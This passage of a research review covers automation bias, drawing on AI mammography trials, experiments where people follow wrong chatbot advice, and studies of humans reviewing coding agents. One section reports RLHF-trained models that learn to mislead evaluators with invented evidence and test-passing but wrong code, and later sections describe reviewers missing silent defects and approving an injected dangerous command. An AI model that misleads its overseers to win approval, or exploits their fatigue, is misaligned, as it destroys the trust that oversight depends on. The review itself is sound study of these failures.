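At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 of these cancers instead of 20. The gap is consistent with some readers relying on the tag, but its statistical significance is borderline. The figures are also not adjusted for who read the mammograms, and some control readers had seen the tag in their worklist. Reliance on the tag does not fit the recall figures well, because readers reassured by it should have recalled fewer of these women, but the AI group recalled slightly more.

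Examinations with the tag took a median of 16 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for those the AI left unclassified. Readers may have searched the tagged examinations less thoroughly, or those examinations may just have been easier to read. Reading times from the control group could have distinguished between these explanations, but Eisemann and colleagues did not record them.

Even if the tag did cause 16 missed cancers, that would be far fewer than the 204 cancers found after an alert, though the women harmed would not be the ones who benefited.

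### Other trials and new results

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, compares the Swedish trial with two others. In ScreenTrustCAD, also Swedish, one radiologist and an AI system together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0 to 9%). In the Korean AI-STREAM study, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without. The meta-analysis combines the three results into a single estimate but advises against using it because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

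Of these trials, AI-STREAM comes closest to testing one reader with and without an aid. In ScreenTrustCAD, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not know the AI's results when they read, so the AI could not have influenced their first judgement. Its gain in detection was smaller than that of MASAI, where readers saw the scores. This comparison gives no sign that showing readers the scores reduces detections, though the two trials used different software and allocated readers differently.

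*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on the ScreenTrustMRI trial, which used AI after the mammograms had been read. The AI identified high-risk women among those with negative mammograms. Those who then had an MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower than those who did not. This is a promising way to avoid over-reliance on AI, because the AI's output leads to a new image instead of an opinion about the old one. The approach does not help women whom the AI wrongly places at low risk.

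Larger comparisons are under way. England began a three-year programme with nearly 700,000 women in November 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Researchers in Norway are comparing AI plus one or two radiologists against independent double reading.

### When an imperfect aid helps on average

Experiments show that wrong AI advice can badly mislead experts, but in trials, screening with AI found more cancers. These findings can be consistent because the experiments isolate cases in which the AI is wrong, while the trials average over all cases.

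Suppose an aid is wrong in a share e of cases. It adds g to the reader's accuracy when it is right and subtracts h when it is wrong. It helps overall when

(1 − e)g > eh

which is the same as saying that e is below g ÷ (g + h).

An aid that adds 10 percentage points when right and subtracts 40 when wrong breaks even at an error rate of 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases at error rates below and above 20%.

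| Per 1,000 cases | Aid wrong in 10% | Aid wrong in 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra correct decisions when the aid is right | 90 | 70 |
| Correct decisions lost when the aid is wrong | 40 | 120 |
| Net change | +50 | −50 |

The readers respond to advice the same way in both columns, and only the aid's error rate differs. Dratsch and colleagues set the error rate in their study at 30% to get enough wrong suggestions to study. Their results show how far radiologists follow wrong advice, but not how often a real system would give it.

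The inequality simplifies by treating g and h as fixed. Readers may rely more on an aid that is rarely wrong, in which case h would grow as e fell. Other features of the screening trials may have kept h down. In Sweden, two radiologists read the riskiest examinations, and in both countries readers looked at the images before they saw the marks or alerts.

Accuracy also combines two different errors, missing a cancer and recalling a healthy woman. Since more than 99% of the women are healthy, a small gain in specificity could outweigh a serious loss of sensitivity. It is better to apply the inequality separately to women with cancer and women without it.

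For women with cancer, we can roughly estimate e by treating any score below 10 as wrong. In the first 40,000 women of the Swedish AI group, 208 of the 244 cancers found at screening had a score of 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study, found that the version used in the Swedish trial gave that score to 45% of interval cancers. If these shares hold for the whole AI group, about 77% of its cancers scored 10 and 23% scored lower. The AI then raises overall sensitivity as long as the increase in the detection rate for cancers scored 10 is more than about 0.3 times the decrease for the others. For example, if readers found five percentage points more of the cancers scored 10, they could find up to about 17 points fewer of the others before overall sensitivity fell.

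### Who bears the errors that remain

Any loss falls on women whose cancers the AI scores low. If the Norwegian figure applies, more than half of the 82 interval cancers in the Swedish AI group were in women with scores of 1 to 9. These women had one reader, who knew that the software had scored them as less likely to have cancer. Under standard screening, they would have had two readers who didn't have that information. Many of the cancers may have been invisible on the mammogram, so a second reader would not have found them all.

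Newer software may not help women with interval cancers much. The Norwegian study found that an updated version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score hardly changed, at 44.5%.

AI support may also help less with some types of cancer than with others. In the Swedish trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers of most types but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference was not statistically significant, and Hernström and colleagues cite a retrospective study that does not suggest that the AI scores lobular cancers unusually low. If the software did have such a weakness, however, every clinic using it would share that weakness, whereas two human readers are less likely to have the same one.

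### Correct advice that readers reject

Readers also lose some of the AI's potential benefit by overruling it when it is right. In the first 40,000 women of the Swedish AI group, the software flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk. Despite their instructions, radiologists recalled only 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer. Hernström and colleagues see the low recall rate as evidence that radiologists are needed to keep false positives down. Most of the 301 women who were not recalled probably were false positives, but the figures do not show how many had a cancer that surfaced later.

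The German radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. About 19% of the accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. If cancer was a quarter as common among the rejected alerts, the radiologists rejected about 55 correct ones. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow these women for two to three years, which should show whether the true number is higher or lower.

The pathologists were also reluctant to change their minds, crossing the 25% threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 estimates. The more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, which protects them from its errors but also means they gain less when it is right.

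The same reader can therefore both underuse the AI and rely on it too much. A radiologist might wrongly dismiss an alert about a faint shadow, then clear another woman's scan too quickly because the AI gave it a low score. Telling that radiologist to trust the AI either more or less would make one of these mistakes more likely.

### Readers who get used to the AI

Working with an aid for months could change how readers use it and how well they read without it. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance might grow if radiologists come to regard the AI as safe. But Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the AI better and trusted it more as they saw the results of their recalls.

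Subtracting the interim results from the final ones gives a rough picture of what happened later in the trial.

| Cancers found per 1,000 women | First 80,000 women | Remaining 26,000 or so |
|---|---|---|
| AI-supported | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Double reading | 5.1 | 4.6 |

The rise in the AI group is consistent with a learning effect. The fall in the control group could mean that regular use of AI weakened the radiologists' unaided reading, since the same radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which one. If so, the AI's advantage would look larger than it was. However, chance could easily explain both changes, because the last column is based on only 94 and 59 cancers.

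A better study of lost skill would give radiologists the same kind of unaided test before and after months of using the AI. It would also give the same tests to colleagues who had never used it, because otherwise researchers could mistake a change in the patients or the equipment for a change in skill.

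## Following wrong advice from language models

A screening system marks a place on an image or gives a score, while a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes out an answer and often gives reasons for it. Doctors now ask these models for diagnoses, and researchers have run experiments on what people do when the answer is wrong.

### From a mark to a written answer

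A prompt on a mammogram directs the reader to one spot, which takes seconds to inspect. A language model's written diagnosis is harder to check because the error may be in a fact, in a step of the argument or in something the text leaves out. Omissions are especially hard to notice because the text reads smoothly without the missing piece. For example, a reviewer can't tell that a contract summary skips a clause without reading the contract.

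Checking can also take as long as doing the task. Suppose a doctor needs 10 minutes to reach a diagnosis, and properly checking the model's diagnosis means going through the same records for just as long. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases and the check catches 95% of errors, checking is worthwhile when an error would be worse than losing about 105 minutes of the doctor's time. A wrong diagnosis is usually far worse than that. But a doctor who checks every answer this way saves no time, so the model saves time only in cases the doctor doesn't check fully.

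People may not check an answer that sounds right, even when checking it is much easier than finding it, as with the solution to an equation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

### Physicians with altered recommendations

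Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course whose topics included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

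| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 percentage points for the score (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and 18.3 points for the first-choice diagnosis (10.0 to 26.6). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

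If the errors affected only the three altered cases, where the recommendation was wrong, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was still right in about 62% of them. That is a large drop from 90%.

Like the mammography test by Dratsch and colleagues, the trial had no unaided group, so the harm from the errors is uncertain. If physicians would have been right 75% of the time without help, wrong recommendations lowered their accuracy by about 13 points and right ones raised it by about 15. If they would have been right only 62% of the time, the wrong recommendations did no harm, and the second group just missed out on good advice. The trial also does not show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it.

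### Puzzles with and without a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, included people who worked alone. They used seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

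In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give and briefly explain either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Right answers from the chatbot therefore raised accuracy by about 25 points, and wrong ones lowered it by about 14. A study without the baseline in the first row, like the trial of physicians, would have reported only the gap of nearly 40 points, most of which came from the right answers.

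People opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and the chatbot was wrong, they gave its answer about 80% of the time. This figure measures agreement rather than over-reliance, because more than half of the answers were wrong even without a chatbot, and people tend to think of the chatbot's wrong answer themselves. Assuming the chatbot's wrong answers affected only people who opened the chat, those answers lowered accuracy in these cases by about 27 points. Most people who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would probably have been wrong anyway.

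The chatbot was wrong about half the time but still helped on average. Correct advice brought a gain of 25 points and wrong advice a loss of 14, so by the break-even rule for an imperfect aid, the chatbot would have helped until it was wrong in about 64% of cases. It helped only because people did so badly alone, and it would harm someone who could already solve nearly all the puzzles.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, and confidence did not fall measurably as the number of wrong answers increased.

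Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own intuition and deliberation. They regard it as broader than automation bias because the person stops reasoning instead of just making a particular error. But their measure counts anyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, including someone who thought hard about the explanation and found it convincing, or someone who had already made the same mistake. The experiments are good evidence that wrong answers lower accuracy, but weaker evidence about how much people thought.

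### Fewer people admit that they don't know

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still decline to answer questions when a model offers an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their model almost always got wrong, and compared people who had access to its answers with people who did not.

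In the first experiment, people without the model said "I don't know" to 36% of the questions, and people with it to 6%. The third experiment also measured confidence and accuracy. With no money at stake, the results were:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "I don't know" | 17% | 1% |
| Correct | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 30 | 76 |

In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically, and "I don't know" responses still fell from 35% to 1%. So the effect does not depend on people choosing to ask for help.

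Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this reliance cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that. Someone who has not seen a film may reasonably expect a chatbot to know more about it, and newer models did get many of the same questions right. The experiments establish that people did worse with wrong advice than when working alone, but not that following it was careless.

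### From the first question to the last

These figures are all averages over several questions, so they don't show whether people relied on the model more over time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tracked reliance from one question to the next. Students first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser based on GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. For the first four questions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong.

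In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often they adopted the adviser's answer when it differed from their own.

| | First conversation | Fourth conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser always right | 80% | 95% |
| Adviser right half the time | 77% | 54% |
| Adviser always wrong | 56% | 35% |

In a second experiment, students received no feedback, and their reliance did not change systematically over the conversations. On the fifth question, about 90% switched to the adviser's answer, whether it had been right about all four earlier questions or wrong about all four. Reliance was high from the start, and people reduced it only when they learned that the adviser had been wrong.

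The fifth question in these experiments was one that the student had been very unsure about, and unsure people may switch anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of switching without any influence from the adviser as

chance of switching = (1 − confidence) ÷ 2

where 1 is complete certainty and 0 is a pure guess. It averaged 40% for these questions, so a switch rate of 90% overstates the adviser's influence.

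A third experiment, with 420 students, removed most of this problem. The last question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the formula gives only a 2.5% chance of switching. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the adviser, while others saw only a one-line hint stating the answer.

| Gave up a correct answer | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
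|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Each student's own earlier answer serves as the baseline, so it is clear that advice overturned correct judgements. A comparison group that reconsidered its answers without advice would have been useful, but it is hard to believe that many of its students would have abandoned answers they were 95% sure of.

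Feedback made students less likely to follow wrong advice from an adviser with a bad record, but more likely to follow it from one with a good record. After learning that the adviser had been right four times, two thirds of students gave up a correct answer on its advice. People who review a good model's output are likely to be vulnerable in the same way.

The adviser was instructed to persuade and allowed to give false information, so an ordinary chatbot would probably be less persuasive. Five questions are also very few compared with a day's work, and four errors in a row would be unusual for a good model. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens after hundreds of correct answers.

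### What explanations do

In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of students overall, while bare hints persuaded 17%. This is some of the best evidence that written argument makes a wrong answer more persuasive. It does not isolate the effect of fluency or a confident tone, because the conversations also contained reasons and let the adviser respond to objections. Across all four experiments, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion.

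A language model can give reasons for an answer whether or not the answer is right. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against the same answers, and these arguments changed how plausible people judged the answers to be. People do have some resistance to false arguments. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students usually answered the first question with confidence, and the adviser then persuaded them 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. The difference disappeared on questions where students had little confidence, presumably because they knew too little to spot the flaws in the false arguments.

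Radiologists may make better use of explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The researchers left the model's errors in the output. The last column shows how often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis when the model's first diagnosis was wrong. It shows a range where this share differed between correct and incorrect explanations.

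| Output | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with working alone | Agreed with a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this reasoning helps physicians recognise the model's errors. The last column supports this conclusion when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not with a single diagnosis, since radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about equally often in the first and third rows. These figures measure only agreement, so they may include mistakes that radiologists would have made unaided.

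The three formats also contained different errors, and the step-by-step output was right most often. It still had an advantage in one analysis that adjusted for correctness, but no significant advantage in another that was limited to cases where all three formats were right or all were wrong. The step-by-step format gave only four wrong diagnoses, too few to show that reasoning protects radiologists from bad advice. The evidence against the list is stronger, though it may also reflect harder cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages physicians from thinking of others.

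### Deadlines, rewards and expertise

A deadline makes people less accurate, but it does not clearly make them follow wrong advice more often. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. Participants who opened the chat gave the chatbot's wrong answer 72% of the time with the deadline and 75% without it. Over all three experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points without a chatbot and by 11.3 points when the chatbot was wrong. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists likewise did not overturn correct estimates more often under time pressure.

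A third experiment, with 450 people, combined payment for correct answers with immediate feedback. Participants who received both payment and feedback rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% of those who received neither. Shaw and Nave interpret this as a reduction in cognitive surrender, but each participant also solved a puzzle unaided, which makes that interpretation less straightforward.

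| Correct answers | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Loss from wrong advice | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

Payment and feedback made people more accurate in every row, but most of all when they worked unaided. Wrong advice did at least as much harm as before, compared with working alone, though the increase from 11.7 to 18.7 points could easily be chance. People became better at the puzzles, which may explain some of the extra rejections.

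Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment without feedback. People gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for "I don't know". When paid this way, they asked for advice slightly less often and gave more correct answers. Their shortfall compared with unaided people shrank from 18 points to 16 in one experiment, and from 17 to 11 in another that reminded them of the payment before every question. Payment seems to help a little, but most of the shortfall remained.

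The evidence on expertise is mixed. Experts have more knowledge to check a model's answer against, but they also have less to gain from it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions sharply reduced the benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

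### Training a model to win approval

In these experiments, researchers chose the errors or selected questions that the model would get wrong. Ordinary training might also make errors more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the model to give answers that the second program rates highly. If raters approve of answers that only look right, the training rewards those answers too.

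*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each response. The other wrote programs, and 10 students had 10 minutes to judge each one. After RLHF training, evaluators approved more of the models' output, although it was hardly more often correct. The table shows how often they accepted wrong output.

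| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward based on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

No evaluator judged the questions without a model, so the study compares two models rather than aided and unaided people. But each question about a passage had only two answers, so someone guessing would have accepted a wrong answer from the model half the time. Evaluators accepted slightly fewer than half of the model's wrong answers before it was trained and clearly more than half afterwards, so the trained model's arguments were misleading them.

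The evaluators kept up their effort. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on its programs after training than before. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read. The trained model also produced more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

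That last result is partly due to the study's design. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the students mostly relied on simple tests. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people much less often, so the problem lies in what the training rewards rather than in training itself.

Wen's models had seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to today's chatbots. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that people who rated model answers did not notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. The programs trained on the altered ratings showed no visible change in standard measures of quality. Developers could therefore train on approval that raters never gave without noticing.

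### Right advice that people do not use

People can also fail to benefit from a model that is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians diagnosed written cases using their usual resources, either with or without GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the study included 50 physicians, and median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

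The trial compares physicians who could use the model with those who could not, and it does not show whether the physicians ignored good advice. Some may have, but others may have asked poor questions and never received the answer that the researchers got from the same model.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 29% of responses were wrong even when the chatbot was set up to give the right answer. People opened the chat on 54% of these puzzles and rejected its answer 7% of the time when they did, so rejected advice accounts for about four of the 29 percentage points. The other roughly 25 points come from puzzles on which people did not open the chat.

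Newer trials in medicine have produced larger benefits for some users. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students were randomly assigned to diagnose cases with or without a model. Those with the model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. On a case of a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with the model were right, and none of the others were. The students with the model had much to gain from its advice and evidently took it. The trial cannot show whether they would have noticed a wrong answer, and students who could not diagnose the case alone would have had little to check the model's answer against.

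The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study were more selective. They gave the model's diagnosis in 75 to 94% of the cases where it was right, depending on the format and quality of the explanation. The model alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those who could see its answers. Some radiologists rejected correct diagnoses, and others accepted wrong ones.

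## Reviewing the work of coding agents

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files and run programs. It can do damage before anyone has read its output, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until someone acts on it. Most people who supervise coding agents are programmers. The evidence on how well they do it is recent and comes mainly from one laboratory experiment, records of public code reviews, surveys, and data from Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code.

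### Finished work and requests to act

An agent may return a finished change to a program, or stop partway through to ask permission for an action such as deleting a file or installing a package. In both cases, a person can approve, reject or investigate.

Finished changes usually arrive as a pull request, a page that shows which lines would change and whether the automatic tests passed. The reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), reviewers mainly struggle to understand the context of a change, as they did when people wrote all the code.

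Reviewing a permission request differs from reviewing code because the reviewer has to predict the effects of an action that has not happened yet, and those effects may never appear in the finished code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

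Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% said that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. These are self-reports from volunteers, and approving a familiar, harmless action at a glance can be sensible, so the survey does not measure how many errors reviewers let through.

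### Silent defects in a laboratory

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) counted errors directly. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, and a coding agent wrote the first version of every program. Two programs were correct, two had a visible failure (the automatic checks failed and a comment explained the problem), and two had a silent defect that the checks did not reveal.

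Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before moving on, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures. Of the 71 silent defects with usable results, they resolved only 28 (39%). After 34 of the 43 tasks in which they left the defect in place (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager could not have used it to identify the faulty programs.

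Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time went to repairing the program, so the difference does not prove that checking for longer would have found more defects. Skill seemed to help, as advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

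The experiment had no unaided group, so it does not show how many of the misses automation bias caused. In the hardest task, the program merged two classes in a timetable if one ended exactly when the next began. Only one participant in 12 fixed this, but programmers also make such boundary errors in their own code. If people working alone left such errors in 40% of their programs, the agent would account for about 21 of the 61 percentage points.

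### From a generic check to a repair

Most participants who missed a defect had checked something. Dissanayake and colleagues used the logs to work out how far each check got. In their billing task, for example, the program had to add up a gym member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The faulty version ignored refunds as well.

1. A generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent whether its code is right, would not necessarily expose the fault.
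2. A relevant check tests something that the task specifically requires. A participant might enter a cancelled charge, but the program handles those correctly, so the test passes.
3. A revealing check pairs a charge of, say, $50 with a refund of $50. The total should be zero, and the program gives $50.
4. The participant has to recognise that $50 is wrong.
5. The participant then has to repair the program.

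The table shows how many of the silent-defect tasks reached each stage.

| | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) | Both (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any check beyond the required ones | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Relevant check | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Revealing evidence | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Defect recognised | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Defect repaired | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all of these stages, which brings the total to 28.

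Of the 43 unresolved defects, six remained because the participant relied on the required checks alone and 23 because the participant made only generic checks. In these two thirds of the failures, the participant had not tested any specific requirement. In five other tasks, the participant tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect.

In another five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not understand what it meant, like the students who opened every reading in the life-support simulation and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

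Most of these participants kept checking, but their checks had little chance of finding the error. Telling them to check more might just have produced more generic checks. The stages are approximate because the researchers inferred each participant's purpose from messages and test inputs, and close reading of code may leave no trace in a log. In fact, participants spent a larger share of the time without typing on tasks where they resolved the defect (62%) than on the other tasks (43%).

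### What changed during the experiment

Participants resolved 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. They made extra checks equally often in both rounds but were more likely to recognise the defect in the second. Their confidence hardly changed.

This is the opposite of a vigilance decrement, but we can infer little from it about ordinary work, because participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the second round. One said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Participants who had just learned they had missed an error had good reason to look harder, and they had also practiced. Feedback had a similar effect on the students who stopped following a chatbot once they knew it had been wrong.

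Dissanayake and colleagues also examined how a visible failure affected participants' performance on later tasks. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure makes people briefly more alert and that a single success is enough to undo this.

The second figure comes from only six people and is lower than the explanation predicts. Participants resolved about 40% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If a failure only made them alert for a while, their performance should have returned to about 40%, but it fell to 9%. The gap remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but those six people may have been weaker reviewers than the rest. A larger experiment could easily find a much smaller effect.

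### Approval rates on GitHub

In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of pull requests that coding agents had submitted on GitHub between January and July 2025. The reviews came from 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 such requests. The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half.

The average approval rate rose from 30.5% to 36.6%. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving and 28% became less so. (The other reviews were not all rejections, since many reviewers only left comments.)

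Yu and colleagues examined whether reviewers' comments became vaguer or more repetitive over time, which might suggest that reviewers had stopped paying attention. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific code and how often they requested action. None of the four measures declined significantly over 10,104 comments. The content of each reviewer's comments changed over time, but in different directions for different reviewers.

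*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same reviews, counted comments instead of judging their quality. The number of comments per review fell by 22% between reviewers' first and last reviews, and the number of words fell by 28%. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. As an explanation, the paper favours habituation, in which reviewers inspect less after many good experiences, over a reasonable increase in trust.

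The fall in comments is weak evidence that reviewers are reading less carefully. Reviewers comment mostly when they object to something, so a reviewer who finds less to object to will approve more and comment less, however carefully they read. The longer wait doesn't show whether people read more slowly or more quickly either, because it includes the time a request spent in the queue.

The main difficulty is that nobody measured whether the approved code was correct. Suppose 60% of submissions are initially sound, and a reviewer approves 45% of the sound ones and 10% of the faulty ones, for an overall approval rate of 31%. That rate could rise to about 37% in two very different ways.

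| Per 1,000 submissions | At first | Better code, same reviewer | Same code, less careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound submissions | 600 | 760 | 600 |
| Sound submissions approved | 270 | 342 | 270 |
| Faulty submissions approved | 40 | 24 | 96 |
| All approvals | 310 | 366 | 366 |

In the third column, better code has cut the number of faulty submissions that get through from 40 to 24. In the last column, the reviewer has become less careful and the number has more than doubled. The two cases look the same in the GitHub records.

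The researchers ruled out some explanations for the rise in approval of agents' code. Approval of code written by people in the same projects did not rise, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The size of the agents' changes stayed about the same. Approval was also more closely related to the number of agent submissions a person had reviewed than to the date, which suggests that new versions of the agents don't explain the whole rise.

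But each reviewer's experience increases with the date, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so it is hard to separate the effect of experience from the effect of date. A team that works with an agent for months may also learn to give it clearer instructions and more suitable tasks. The code would then improve as the reviewer gained experience, which would justify a higher approval rate.

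### Requests for permission

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. The high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. Plans may also deserve more objections, because a harmless plan can still differ from what the user wanted.

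Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

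That decline is the closest thing in this field to Mackworth's result, and it is much steeper than anything in the studies of mammogram readers. There are several reasons to be careful with it:

- Each tester met one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who clicked through everything may have reached 50 requests more often than careful ones.
- The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would cost them nothing.
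- Anthropic did not publish how often they refused harmless commands, so nobody can tell whether they lost discriminability or just became less willing to refuse.
- The company was arguing for a new product setting in which an automatic check replaces most requests.

People miss far fewer threats when they expect them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Over 409,000 decisions, players missed about a third of the threats, while the paid testers missed 86%. The prevalence effect predicts this difference, although the commands and the people were different too.

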